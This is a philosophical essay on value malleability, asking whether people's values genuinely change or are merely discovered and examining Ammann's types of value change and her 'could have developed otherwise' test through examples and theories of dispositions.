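# Value malleability: what it means for an agent's values to change, and how change differs from discovery

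## What the thesis of value malleability claims

Value malleability is the thesis that an agent's values can change, and usually do, during her life. The rival fixed-value view is that an agent's values, or at least the fundamental ones, stay the same while her knowledge, methods and understanding of herself change. The dispute is mostly about ordinary cases. Nora Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, mentions a child who cares about animals and wants to become a vet, and who later starts to care about the arts and wants to become a violinist.

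Suppose the girl does become a violinist. We could say that her values changed. At seven she cared about animals and hardly noticed music, and at thirty she cares most about music and pays little attention to animals. Or we could say that she discovered what she already valued. In that case, she cared about music before she knew it, or she cared about something more basic, such as doing a difficult thing well, and took some years to see that the violin suited her better than veterinary work. A value that a person supposedly holds before she is aware of it or acts on it is called a latent value.

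Polling people at various ages would not settle whether their values change, though one reader of Ammann's essay commented that it would. The girl gives different answers at seven and at thirty under both descriptions, so a poll would show that something about her changed, but not that her values did. To show that, one needs to know what it is to value something.

### Valuing, desiring and preferring

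A mother spends a lot of money on a trip to Bayreuth to hear Wagner's operas. Her daughter agrees that opera is a great art and would be sorry to see the state stop paying for it, but she never goes, and her friends would find it very odd if she flew to Germany for a performance. Both women believe that opera is valuable, but only the mother values it.

Some philosophers have denied that there is a difference. Michael Smith wrote in 1992 that to value a thing simply is to believe it valuable. Kubala (2017), in *Valuing and Believing Valuable*, explains why many others now disagree: valuing takes feeling and motivation, which are limited, but a person can in principle judge any number of things to be good. The daughter has other things to care about, so she need not be irrational or half-hearted.

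Kubala uses Samuel Scheffler's account, which has four conditions for valuing something non-instrumentally. For example, someone who values going to the opera believes that it is good. She is prone to certain emotions about it, such as ecstasy at the end of *Götterdämmerung* or disappointment when bad weather stops a performance. She experiences those emotions as appropriate. She also tends to treat facts about opera as reasons when she decides what to do, so a performance on Thursday counts in favour of keeping Thursday free. The daughter meets only the condition about belief.

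The requirement that the emotions seem appropriate also distinguishes valuing from desiring. A smoker who is trying to quit badly wants a cigarette and wishes he didn't. The desire moves him, but he regards it as alien to him. David Lewis tried to capture the difference using desires alone. *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (Tenen 2022) reports his view that to value something is to desire to desire it. On this account too, the smoker doesn't value smoking, because he doesn't want to want a cigarette.

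Preferences also differ from values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses the term for an agent's comparative evaluation of two things. People have preferences among things they do not value at all, such as two dates for a dentist visit, and those preferences change when their schedules change. So even if a person's preferences have changed many times, that is weak evidence that her values have changed.

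Kubala thinks Scheffler's list is too long. He describes someone who loves a trashy television show, makes sure to watch it, would be upset if the network dropped it and thinks the upset would be fitting, yet cannot name anything good about it. Kubala argues that this person values the show without believing it valuable. A defender of Scheffler can reply that the person must implicitly believe the show is valuable. Kubala answers that the only evidence for this hidden belief would be the feelings and habits it is supposed to explain. If he is right, as he seems to be, a change of belief about what is good is neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in what someone values.

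To value something is, roughly, to care about it, to find one's caring appropriate, and to give it weight in deciding what to do, usually while believing that it is good. How much value change there is depends partly on whether someone can lose these dispositions and still have the value. In *Do you believe in Deep Down?*, Jahn and Beck (2023) imagine Barak, a devoted partner who becomes seriously depressed. He stops working through quarrels with Abby, her good and bad news hardly affects him, and he no longer considers her needs when making decisions. Yet when asked whether he values the relationship, he sincerely says yes. On what Jahn and Beck call the surface-account, valuing consists in having enough of the characteristic dispositions to act, feel and deliberate, so Barak has lost the value. On the layer-account, valuing is an underlying mental state that represents the thing as valuable,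 and the dispositions are only its usual effects, so Barak may still have the value.

One could object that the depression only masks Barak's dispositions, since a drug that lifted it might bring them all back. Jahn and Beck reply by distinguishing a disposition to give weight to Abby's needs from a disposition to do so *when not depressed*, and they say Barak lacks the first. They admit that people who accept the surface-account can still disagree about which dispositions count.

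The surface-account makes genuine value change common, perhaps implausibly so, because dispositions strengthen and weaken with health and habit. The layer-account fits the fixed-value view better, since a value could in theory survive with almost no outward sign. Neither account settles the dispute, though, because even the mental state that the layer-account posits can form and disappear.

### Final and instrumental value

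A person values something finally when she values it for its own sake, and instrumentally when she values it as a means to something else. She can do both at once, as in Tenen's example of a cyclist who values a bike for winning races and also appreciates the sleek design that makes it fast.

Writers use these terms differently. The EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* uses "terminal value" and "intrinsic value" interchangeably for the value a thing has for its own sake. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, separate intrinsic value from final value. Intrinsic value, in the sense they take from G. E. Moore, depends only on a thing's internal properties, while final value is the value it has as an end. A family heirloom shows why one might want both terms. Its owner may cherish it for its own sake, and do so because it was her grandmother's, which is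 a fact about its history. Tenen reserves "instrumental" for causal means. On his terms, a miner who values a canary as a sign of safe air, or a cook who values sugar as part of a cake, values it "non-finally" but not instrumentally. For the question of whether values change, these cases belong with the means.

Kubala offers a test for telling the two apart. If someone values a thing only instrumentally, she would give it up without a sense of loss once she could get the same goods some other way. The test needs care because sometimes there is no other way to get them. Tenen describes Candace, who loses a ring that her partner got from a grandmother. She values the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring will do. Tenen proposes looking instead at where the person's reasons come from. She values a thing non-finally when she takes on those reasons because she wants the thing to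 contribute to something else.

Value malleability is interesting only as a thesis about final values, because everyone in the debate, even the firmest believer in fixed values, agrees that people often swap one means for another. Suppose the future violinist wanted to be a vet because it pleased her father, and took up the violin when she noticed that it pleased him more. She changed only her means of pleasing him. If instead she sat up at night with a sick rabbit for the rabbit's sake, and twenty years later would make no effort to help one, she seems to have lost a final value.

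### How much the thesis claims

Ammann writes that values "can (and typically do) undergo some form of change", for instance over the course of a person's life. "Some form" is deliberately broad and covers gaining a value, making one more precise, or giving one up. She argues that the thesis better explains how people reason and behave, so she does not have to show that fixed values are impossible.

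The thesis is the first premise of her argument about AI in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of essays. She adds that some ways of changing people's values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems can increasingly affect how people's values change. She concludes that the people who design such systems must avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones. She draws the same conclusion in the abstract of *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper from the same year. The first premise is about human beings, and one can assess it without an opinion on the rest of the argument.

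The words "can" and "typically do" carry separate claims, and there is a stronger claim nearby that Ammann does not make.

The claim that values *can* change contradicts only the strictest fixed-value view, which holds that no final value ever changes and that every apparent case is really a change in beliefs, means or self-knowledge. A single genuine case, however unusual, is enough to refute that view.

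The claim that values *usually* change needs much more support. It contradicts someone who accepts that religious conversions occasionally change people's values but thinks that ordinary growing up and growing old leave them unchanged. A few striking biographies will not and should not persuade him, because he needs evidence about ordinary lives. The claim is also ambiguous, since "values typically change" could mean that most people change some of their values or that most of anyone's values change. Ammann's arguments support the first, more modest reading. The argument she would keep if she could keep only one is that people run into situations on which they have no view yet, and its conclusion is that they must *sometimes* undergo a change of values. This is consistent with someone keeping nine-tenths of her values for life.

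The claim that *every* value can change contradicts the belief in a permanent core, but Ammann leaves room for something close to one. She thinks it realistic that evolution has hardwired some values, such as not being hungry, more deeply than others, and that these are less likely to change. So someone who believes in a small fixed core and a large, changeable remainder can accept her thesis, provided that the remainder consists of things people value for their own sake. If they add that everything outside the core is only a means to it, they return to the strictest view and have to reject even the claim that values can change.

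The claim that every value can change is also independent of the claim that values usually do change. In a closed and uniform village, every value might be open to change even though hardly anyone's values changed.

Whether values *ought* to stay fixed is a separate question. The central theorem of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, puts conditions on the preferences an agent has at one time and does not forbid her to have different ones later. Ammann's remark that under this theory any change of values counts as undesirable or irrational, and that an agent may rationally revise only her strategies, therefore overstates what the theorem shows. Even if the theorem did forbid such changes, someone who thinks that an ideally rational agent would keep her values for ever could still agree that people's values change.

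### Two senses of discovery

It is natural to say that the violinist "discovered music when she was eleven", and this seems to support the fixed-value view, since discovering something implies that it was already there. But the sentence doesn't specify what was already there.

One answer is that the person discovers the music and whatever makes it worth caring about. Many philosophers think that some things are valuable whether or not anyone values them, and on their view a girl who is overwhelmed by a concert may be learning something true about the world. But her *valuing* of music is still new. Before the concert she had no feelings about music, never thought of it as a reason to do anything, and would not have missed it. Similarly, an astronomer who discovers a comet did not already believe in it, even though it was already there. Discovering that something is valuable can therefore change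 a person's values, and is one of the better ways for them to change. The discovery can also leave them unchanged. Someone may become convinced that opera is magnificent and, like the daughter, still stay at home.

The other answer is that her valuing was already there, and she only became aware of it or began to act on it. This is value discovery in the strict sense, and it does happen. Kubala's main character, Rafael, thinks that professional sport is a waste of time. While living in Munich during the 2008 European football championship, he starts going to pubs for the matches and reading up on the German players, and he is miserable when Germany loses the final. At this stage he values football but doesn't know it. When somebody points this out, he learns a fact about himself.

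Rafael's story contains a change followed by a discovery. He did not care about football when the tournament began, but he came to care about it and later noticed that he did. If he had noticed only years afterwards, he might easily have thought he had been a football fan all his life.

If someone had asked the violinist at seven whether she would rather spend her life with animals or with music, she might have had no answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. A gap is uniquely resolvable if there is exactly one way to fill it, most naturally because the person already has a complete preference that she could identify by introspection or inference. It is multiply resolvable if there are several ways to fill it and nothing yet determines which. The same distinction applies to values. If the violinist's gap was uniquely resolvable,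 she later discovered what she already valued. If it was multiply resolvable, she could not have found the answer by introspection at seven, because there was none.

The same distinction arises when people classify real cases. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, includes rules for judging whether a conversation has distorted a user's values. The rules have separate exemptions for helping a user articulate values she already held and for moral learning, in which she thinks over a new view and feels that it authentically represents her values, even though her position has changed. That feeling doesn't show whether she changed her values or articulated existing ones, because a person who has really changed will usually feel that her new values are her own.

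So the violinist's certainty at thirty that she had always cared most about music is poor evidence of what she cared about at seven. A defender of fixed values needs evidence from when she was seven, or a reason to think she could not have turned out otherwise.

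## Three kinds of value change, and behaviour that only looks like change

Ammann names three kinds of value change and gives an example of each. A person can replace one value with another, add a new one, or come to hold an old value in a different form.

In *replacement*, someone adopts a new value that displaces her old value on the same issue. Anna eats meat, then changes her mind about whether animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. In *development*, someone adopts a new value without displacing an old one. Bob values courage, and comes to value compassion as well. In *refinement*, someone adopts a more nuanced, elaborate or context-sensitive version of a value she already has. Clara used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying false things. Later she thinks that it also rules out deceiving people without saying anything literally false.

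Ammann rightly doesn't claim that the three kinds exclude one another or that they cover every case. If Anna had always minded cruelty to dogs, we could just as well call her change a refinement of that concern. Someone who loses interest in chess and takes up nothing in its place fits none of the definitions. A woman who has always cared about both her work and her family, and who starts to put her family first after her father's stroke, doesn't fit them either. The glossary of IPBES, an intergovernmental body that assesses research on biodiversity, does count cases like hers, because it defines *value change* to include changes in how people prioritise their values in particular contexts. If valuing something partly consists in giving it weight in one's decisions, as Scheffler thinks, then a large and lasting shift of weight is a change in what she values.

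The classification matters less than whether the examples are genuine cases of value change. Ammann stipulates that Anna's values changed, but with a real person we would have to find out. And someone who believes values are fixed can say that Anna learned a fact about animals, Bob learned something about himself, and Clara worked out what she had always meant by honesty.

### What would make the three cases genuine

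Bernard Williams (1981), in *Internal and external reasons*, describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He wants to drink what is in the bottle, but will stop wanting to when he finds out what it is. We wouldn't say that his values had changed, since he wanted gin all along.

Anna may be like this man. Suppose she has always hated causing pain but believed that pigs feel hardly any. She reads about pigs, learns that she was wrong, and stops eating them. Her old aversion to causing pain and her new belief are enough to explain her change in diet, so we don't need to suppose that she gained a new value.

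Anna's case is a genuine change in values only if her old values and her new information together don't fully explain what she does. Perhaps she grew up on a farm and knew that pigs suffer, but never thought of this as a reason not to eat bacon. Now she does, and nothing she has learned about pigs explains the difference.

The case is harder to classify if Anna visits a slaughterhouse and comes out a vegetarian, although she could have described the whole procedure beforehand. Williams thinks that imagining more concretely what something would involve can make a person lose her desire for it or acquire new desires. A believer in fixed values will probably reply that the visit gave Anna more information, because she now knows what the place is like. But another visitor might see everything she saw and go on eating pork without a qualm. If the information was the same, the two must differ in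 something else. The believer can say that they already differed in what they cared about, but then he is claiming that Anna had a concern for animals that she hadn't noticed, rather than that she only learned a fact about them. He would explain Bob the same way.

People can be ignorant of their own motivations, as Williams accepts. Bob, for example, might be a fire officer who prides himself on his courage. For years he has stayed late with recruits shaken by a bad night, and has lain awake after a colleague humiliated one of them. He told himself that he was keeping up the crew's nerve. At fifty he notices that he simply minds when they are unhappy. This Bob has discovered a value, as Rafael did with football.

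Bob's case is a genuine change in values only if the younger Bob didn't care about shaken recruits, as opposed to caring without having a word for it. Perhaps they bored him, their distress made no difference to his plans, and he saw nothing wrong with that. The older Bob's kindness must also be more than a new way to get something he already wanted, such as putting fires out faster.

Could the younger Bob have been compassionate unconsciously? According to Williams, a motivation that someone is unaware of gives him a reason to do something only if doing it could answer a question that he might deliberate about with that motivation as one of his starting points. Unconscious motives often fail this condition, because the actions they help to explain may be related to them only symbolically. For example, if Bob used to visit injured recruits out of buried guilt about his brother, the guilt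 explains the visits, but they did nothing for the brother and weren't acts of compassion for the recruits. A hidden motive behind Bob's early kindnesses would have to be concern for the recruits to count as compassion. If there were no early kindnesses, and no sympathy that he was holding back, it is hard to see what hidden compassion would explain.

Whether Clara's values changed depends on details that Ammann leaves out. Suppose that at fifteen Clara asked a friend whether he had been reading her diary, and he answered, truthfully, that he hadn't touched it all day. He had read it the night before. If she was furious when she found out and called him dishonest, then she already objected to deception, and "don't say false things" was just a poor summary of her view. She could improve the summary without changing what she valued. Suppose instead that she gave similar answers herself, was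 rather proud of never lying, and would have defended them if anyone had complained. If she is now ashamed of those answers, her values have changed.

A third possibility may be the most common. At fifteen, Clara had never thought about misleading truths. If someone had described one to her, she would have hesitated, and nothing she felt, believed or tended to do would have settled whether it was dishonest. Some years later, the question is settled. Did her value change, or did she only apply it to a new case?

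### Whether making a value more specific changes it

Applying a value normally leaves it unchanged. Suppose Clara's rule is never to say what she believes to be false. If she believes that a certain sentence is false, it follows that she shouldn't say it, and her rule stays the same. Finding a means to an end also leaves the end unchanged. If all our thinking about what to do took one of these two forms, refinement would never be genuine value change.

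Several philosophers have argued that much of it takes neither form. Aurel Kolnai published "Deliberation is of Ends" in the early 1960s, and *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. Williams credits him with the related point that discovering that an action would cause what one wants is not in itself practical reasoning. Someone who finds out that a drug relieves pain has learned a fact about the drug, but she still has to decide what she wants, for instance whether she would put up with some pain to keep a clear head.

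David Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, distinguishes two ways for a thing to serve an end. Some things bring about an end that is specific and settled beforehand, as when a cloak keeps a cold person warm or a drug relieves pain. Others are constituents of an end, so having them counts as achieving all or part of it. Williams gives the example of people who want entertainment and have to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. If they settle on a curry and a game of cards, they have decided what their entertainment will consist of, not found the cause of something further that they could already have described.

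Elijah Millgram (2008), in *Specificationism*, shows how little a person may have decided when she adopts a goal. In the 1970s and 1980s, French government bodies and their main contractor, Matra Transport, put about half a billion francs into a transport system called Aramis. The traveller would sit in a sort of programmable metro seat, enter a destination and ride there without changes or stops. Someone who spends hours in traffic may well say we should build it, but Millgram asks what exactly we should build. The description is too vague for a supplier to bid on a single part, so the people who want Aramis must first finish deciding what they want.

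Henry Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, calls this relation between a vaguer end and a more definite one "specification", and treats it as an alternative both to deducing conclusions from a rule and to finding means to an end. He thinks specification is possible because the ends people start with are not "absolute" in form, meaning that they need not cover every possible act. If "be honest" already covered every possible act, then whatever Clara later decided about misleading truths would either follow from it or contradict it. If it doesn't, several more definite ideas of honesty can fit the one she began with without following from it. Ammann notes that Clara could have gone in other directions, forming a view about white lies, about whether honesty from duty is as good as honesty that comes naturally, or about how far one must go out of one's way to avoid misleading people.

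Clara is a slightly awkward example of specification, because her idea of honesty gets wider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* notes that people sometimes revise a principle by making it more specific and sometimes by making it more abstract. "Don't deceive" is more abstract than "don't say false things", so if Clara started with the narrow rule, she replaced it with a more general one. If she started with a vague commitment to honesty, the narrow rule was her first attempt to make it definite and the wide rule was her second. Either way, her values changed, unless she meant "don't deceive" from the beginning.

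Someone who believes in fixed values has a good reply. Clara presumably had reasons for choosing her wider idea of honesty, and they came from other things she cared about, such as her friends' trust or not making fools of people. So although "be honest" didn't settle the question by itself, perhaps her values as a whole did, and she only had to notice the answer. Richardson's early work *Rational Deliberation of Ends* relies on something like this. It asks how a person can avoid specifying an end arbitrarily, and points out that her other ends, some of which may conflict, bear on how best to specify it.

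But Clara's other ends can narrow the ways of filling the gap in her idea of honesty without leaving only one. Her concern for her friends' trust counts against misleading them about a diary. It may not bear on letting a stranger believe that she is richer than she is, or on planning a surprise party. The ends that were supposed to settle the answer may also change as she works it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes John Rawls's view that we "work from both ends", sometimes correcting a particular judgement to fit a principle and sometimes the principle to fit a judgement.

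Richardson takes seriously the objection that we can deliberate about ends, but that deliberation which modifies them can't be rational. This objection is important for a theory of practical reason but much less so for value malleability, because an irrational or arbitrary change of values is still a change. If Clara had adopted her wider idea of honesty on a whim and kept it for life, her case would be just as much of a problem for the fixed-value view.

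Scholars have long debated whether Aristotle thought people deliberate about their ends. He seems to deny it, writing that we deliberate about means and not about ends, as a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Wiggins and many others reply that the Greek phrase usually translated as "means" covers anything that pertains to an end, including the question of what counts as the end. Daniela Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks that Aristotle meant what he wrote. In her view, he used "deliberation" only for practical matters within our power, and he thought that our ends come from nature and so are not up to us as individuals. We can still reason about them, search for them and define them, but we don't choose them.

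Cammack's Aristotle only partly supports the fixed-value view. If nature sets the human end, someone who thinks hard about honesty may discover what is good for her, which need not be something she already valued. One of Cammack's objections to the standard reading, taken on its own, also makes refinement look more like genuine change. She argues that deliberating about what counts as the end is deliberating about the end, and that classing it among "things that pertain to the end" erases the distinction between those things and the end itself. If she is right, people who decide what their ends amount to are not just carrying out ends they already had.

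Whether a refinement is genuine depends on how much the person's earlier values left open. If they settled the matter, she has applied them or put them into better words. If they didn't, she now gives weight to something that used to have none for her, so her values have changed even if she still calls the value honesty. One can model refinement formally, but one can't tell from the model which of these happened to Clara. Such changes are also often small, so using them to show that values usually change supports only a modest conclusion.

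### Behaviour that only looks like change

Many people stop eating meat without any change in their values. A lodger might stop because his landlady has threatened to evict him if she smells bacon. He still sees nothing wrong with eating it and will start again when he moves out. Ammann calls this "pretend" change, and her own example is what a person might do at gunpoint. If the lodger stays for ten years, though, he may come to find the smell disgusting, or decide that his landlady has a good argument against eating pigs. A genuine change would then have followed the pretended one, possibly without his noticing when it happened.

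A student who stops buying meat because the price has doubled hasn't changed her values either, and nor would the mother who loves Wagner if she stopped going to Bayreuth because she had lost her money. Only their circumstances are different. Moods can also change behaviour for a few hours. A man who drives behind a lorry full of pigs may be unable to face his sausages that evening and enjoy them the next day. His revulsion is too brief to count as a change of values. It is difficult to say how long a mood must last before it counts, which is partly why Barak's long depression is a hard case.

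Weakness of will, or acting against one's own judgement of what is best, can make it look as if someone has lost a value that she still has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* gives the example of a person who reads on in a mystery novel against her better judgement. Similarly, Anna might eat a bacon sandwich on the way home from a party. She thinks she shouldn't, and the next day she is annoyed with herself. She hasn't gone back to her old values, but if she did it every weekend and stopped minding, we would begin to wonder whether she had.

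Ammann proposes two markers of genuine value change. One is that the person has changed substantively, relative to the whole set of values that describes her, and that the change shows in her practical reasoning and behaviour. This rules out someone who announces that animals matter as much as people do but keeps ordering veal without any unease. The marker includes reasoning because behaviour alone may not distinguish Anna from the lodger. They may eat exactly the same meals, but Anna chooses hers with the pigs in mind, while the lodger is thinking about his landlady.

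The marker isn't enough to tell genuine change from other explanations. On a view that goes back to David Hume, people act on a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it, so a new action may be due to a new desire or only to a new belief. Looking at Anna's reasoning as well as her meals helps only a little. Whether she has just found out that pigs feel pain or has just begun to care about it, she thinks "pigs feel pain" when she reads a menu, and orders the lentils. We can tell the two cases apart only if we know what she believed and cared about earlier.

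Value discovery can also satisfy the marker. When the fire officer notices how much he cares about his recruits, he may reorganise the training, turn down a promotion that would take him away from them, and start mentioning their welfare in meetings. His reasoning and behaviour change a good deal, although he cared about them all along. The marker can miss a real change too. Clara may come to reject misleading truths and then go for years without being tempted to tell one.

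To an observer, a latent value that slowly surfaced would look much like a new one. Ammann therefore adds her other marker, that the person could have taken a different path.

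## The test of whether values could have developed otherwise

Ammann writes that the person could, "in the relevant sense", have taken a different path, as Clara could have by refining her idea of honesty in another direction. Ammann concedes that if Clara could not have developed differently, someone may object that nothing new appeared and that a fixed, latent value merely unfolded.

A photographic print makes the objection plausible. The paper is blank when it goes into the developing tray, and a face appears a minute later. But the light that fell on the paper had already determined whose face it would be, and the developer only made it visible. If something about Clara at fifteen had determined her later view of honesty in the same way, it would be natural to say that she had held that view all along.

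Ammann concedes in a footnote that the phrase "in the relevant sense" leaves a lot unspecified, and suggests that a common-sense reading is enough for her argument. But common sense doesn't settle the hard cases, because people use "could have" in several senses, and Clara's change may count as genuine in only some of them.

### What to hold fixed

Lewis (1976) argues in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* that saying something can happen means it is compatible with certain facts, and that the context determines which facts. For example, Lewis could speak Finnish in the sense that his larynx and nervous system allowed it, unlike an ape's, but not in the sense that he was able to hold a conversation, because he had never learnt the language. He thought either answer was fine as long as we don't switch between them.

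Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on "The Paradoxes of Time Travel"*, objects that testing for mere logical compatibility gives the wrong results. Speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learnt it, and also with Donald Trump's being President, which is irrelevant to whether someone can speak Finnish. So when we ask what Clara could have come to value, we should test for compatibility with facts that bear on how values form, and hold fixed how human minds work. Otherwise we would have to say she could have come to care only about gravel, since that is logically possible.

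We should also leave out what happened later. Lewis and Garrett both think that, outside stories about time travel, facts about the future are irrelevant to what someone can do. A fatalist might instead conclude that Clara could never have come to accept white lies because she never did.

Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, calls an outcome "all-in" possible if it is compatible with the entire past and the laws of nature. If determinism is true, only one future is possible in this sense, so neither Clara nor anyone else could have turned out differently. By Ammann's marker, neither a religious conversion nor a head injury that made a gentle man cruel would then be a genuine change of values.

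This can't be what the marker is for. Under determinism, later states follow from earlier ones, but they need not be hidden in them. A river that freezes overnight may have been bound to freeze, yet it was not solid the day before. Randomness doesn't help either. If a chance event in one of Clara's neurons could have sent her either way, she would pass the test, but so would someone who merely noticed an old value, if a chance event could have kept them from noticing it.

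Some philosophers regard all-in possibility as the only real kind. Knowles replies that the more of the actual world we hold fixed, the closer "possible" comes to meaning "actual". He grants that anyone who wants to hold less fixed must give a reason, and that ignorance of the details isn't a good enough one. In Clara's case we have a better reason, which is that we want to know whether what she cared about at fifteen already determined what she cares about now. To find out, we have to hold her earlier values fixed and let other things vary, and even an observer who knew the position of every atom would have to do the same.

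For questions of free will and blame, Knowles recommends the reverse, which is to hold the external circumstances fixed and let some of the agent's own traits, such as her desires and values, vary. An agent can be excused because anyone would have done the same in her circumstances, but not because anyone exactly like her would have. To decide whether to blame Clara for misleading a friend, we need to know what her situation forced on her, whereas to decide whether her values changed, we need to know whether her earlier values could have developed differently.

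Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, offers another way to find alternatives in a deterministic world, by separating what is possible for a physical system from what is possible for an agent. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* explains that many arrangements of particles can realise the same large-scale state. A description of Clara at fifteen that mentions only her beliefs, desires and surroundings might therefore be consistent with several futures, even if her exact physical state was consistent with only one. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, disputes this. He builds a probabilistic model on assumptions he thinks List is committed to, and in that model physical determinism makes it impossible for the agent to do otherwise.

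To find out whether Clara's values could have developed otherwise, we ask how she would have turned out after different experiences. That question has an answer even if determinism is true, so we don't need to settle that dispute first. A pocket calculator is deterministic, but what it displays still depends on which keys someone presses.

People who call a change inevitable often mean something closer to fate than to determinism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* treats these as separable, since a god might will an outcome that the laws of nature alone don't ensure, and deterministic laws might hold in a world without gods or destiny. If Clara was fated to reject misleading truths, she would have done so whatever happened along the way, whereas if her change was only determined, it may have depended on a friend lending her a certain novel. Garrett reports that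 Lewis, in notes found after his death, defined an obstacle as a preventer that "wouldn't go away if things were just a little different". Similarly, we could call a change inevitable if it would still have happened had things gone somewhat differently. Clara's change might be determined without being inevitable in this sense.

So we hold her starting values fixed and vary her experiences. If we vary them without restriction, almost every case passes the test. Williams's man with the petrol would keep wanting what is in the bottle unless somebody told him what it was, so his experiences could lead him either way, although his values are the same in both cases. And nearly anyone could have ended up with different values after a severe head injury or ten years in a cult.

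The obvious remedy is to compare only routes that are equally informative and equally reasonable. Roughly, two routes are equally informative if the person ends up with the same true beliefs about everything relevant. They are equally reasonable if on both she changes by thinking and feeling about what she encounters, and not because of a drug, injury or threat. All such routes lead the man with the bottle to the same outcome, because he will stop wanting to drink from it whenever he learns what is in it. Clara's routes may still lead to different outcomes.

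The restriction applies only to the comparison, so an unreasonable change still counts as a change. The gentle man whose injury made him cruel has certainly changed. But knowing that an injury could have made Clara indifferent to honesty doesn't help us understand what happened when she came to reject misleading truths after long conversations with her friends.

Ammann probably means something close to this, since she describes Clara's alternatives as reasonable ways to refine a value of honesty. Even on this reading, the marker gives the wrong answer in some cases.

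### Inevitable changes and accidental discoveries

At eight, a boy finds love songs stupid and leaves the room when people kiss in a film. At sixteen he is in love. He would give up a place at a better school to stay near his girlfriend, and he thinks anyone who understood would do the same. Suppose he was bound to develop a concern like this at puberty, whatever his experiences. By the marker, this counts as a latent value unfolding. But at eight, although his body was going to change him, he had no romantic feelings, would have thought them silly, and gave romance no weight in his decisions.

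A thing can be certain to acquire a property without already having it. In a workshop where every piece of glass cools, molten glass will inevitably become fragile, but it isn't fragile yet, because a hammer couldn't shatter it. Similarly, even if this body, or the genes that shaped it, made the value inevitable, that doesn't mean either one already contained the value in latent form.

Some illnesses prevent puberty, so the boy might have taken another path after all, but this doesn't seem to rescue the marker. It would make his love a new value in a world with those illnesses and an old one in a world without them, even if he felt and thought exactly the same things in both, which is hard to believe.

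The marker can also fail in the other direction, by mistaking a discovery for a change. Marta grows up far inland, beside a reservoir. She walks round it in all weathers, feels shut in whenever she is away from open water, and once organised a petition to stop the council draining it. She thinks this is because she likes fresh air. At twenty-two she applies for two jobs, and which one she gets depends on whether a train is late. If she gets the one on the coast, she will love the sea as soon as she sees it and realise how much open water has always meant to her. She would have loved it at any age if someone had taken her there. If she gets the other, in a dry inland town, she will be vaguely restless for forty years and never work out why.

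Marta could easily have taken a different path, so by the test of whether values could have developed otherwise, her love of open water seems to be a genuine change. But on the coast she only discovers what she already cared about.

A defender of the marker may reply that the inland route shouldn't count because it is less informative. But we can suppose that the inland Marta reads widely and learns every fact about the sea that the other Marta knows. She fails to learn only that she loves open water. If we count that as missing information, we assume that the love was already there for her to learn about, which is what the marker was meant to establish.

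A change in a person's values is genuine if she lacked a value earlier and has it later. The change can therefore be genuine even if it was inevitable, and a chance event can lead her to discover a value she already had. The other ways her values could have developed are, at best, evidence about which values she had at the start.

### Having a disposition and acquiring one

Marta would have loved the sea if she had seen it, but that does not show that she valued it all along. Whenever an experience leads someone to value a thing, it was presumably already true that she would value it if she had that experience. If this were enough for already having the value, the violinist would already have loved music latently at seven, since she would have loved it if she had heard the right concert. Every value that anyone acquires would likewise count as one they already had, as a believer in fixed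 values claims.

The argument assumes that having a disposition just means that one would respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and lists Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its supporters. On this analysis, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck.

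C. B. Martin found a counterexample. In it, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device called an electro-fink, which makes the wire live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Current would flow if a conductor touched the wire, but until then the wire is dead and isn't disposed to conduct. Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the wire's *lack* of the disposition finkish, because testing for the disposition would also produce it.

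A person can lack a value in the same way. Suppose the opening of the girl's first concert would change what she can enjoy, and the rest of it would then delight her. She doesn't already love music, even though she would if she went.

Lewis repairs the analysis by requiring the thing to have a suitable intrinsic property already. Roughly, a thing is disposed to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if it has an intrinsic property that, together with the stimulus, would cause the response if the thing kept the property long enough. The glass has such a property, which might be its microstructure, but the dead wire does not.

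He adds that the property must be a complete cause as far as the thing's own nature is concerned. A glass might have half of what it needs to break and get the other half only from being struck. The half it has would help cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile while it stands on the shelf. A child with an exceptional ear may be in a similar position. Her ear will help explain why she loves the violin at thirty. But if ten years of lessons and an inspiring teacher had to supply the rest, then at seven she had only part of what it takes to love music.

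Whatever made Marta walk round the reservoir in the rain presumably also makes her love the sea ten years later, and it was already affecting her feelings and decisions at the time of those walks. If she had instead had no interest in water until a storm on the coast overwhelmed her, it might still be true that she would have loved the sea at any age, but she would have acquired the value during the storm.

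It won't always be possible to tell whether an experience revealed a value or created one. Lewis considers asking what a glass would do if someone struck it and its intrinsic character stayed exactly the same. It would not break, because a glass has to bend and vibrate to break. Similarly, a listener's brain has to change for her to feel anything at a concert, so a change in her doesn't show that the concert gave her a new value. There may be no sharp line between the changes through which an old disposition operates and the changes that create a new one. Speed is a poor guide as well, because an electro-fink gives a wire a new disposition instantly. Love at first sight need not have been there beforehand as a disposition.

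A value can also be present without showing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a fragile glass in packing material, which would not break if struck. The packing "masks" the fragility by preventing the break, but the glass remains fragile. An electro-fink running in reverse instead removes the disposition, by making a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it. If Marta's brother drowned in the year she moved to the coast, she might be unable to look at the water. Her grief might be masking her love of the water or might have destroyed it. If she starts walking on the beach again once the grief eases, and needs no new reason to go, the grief was probably masking her love.

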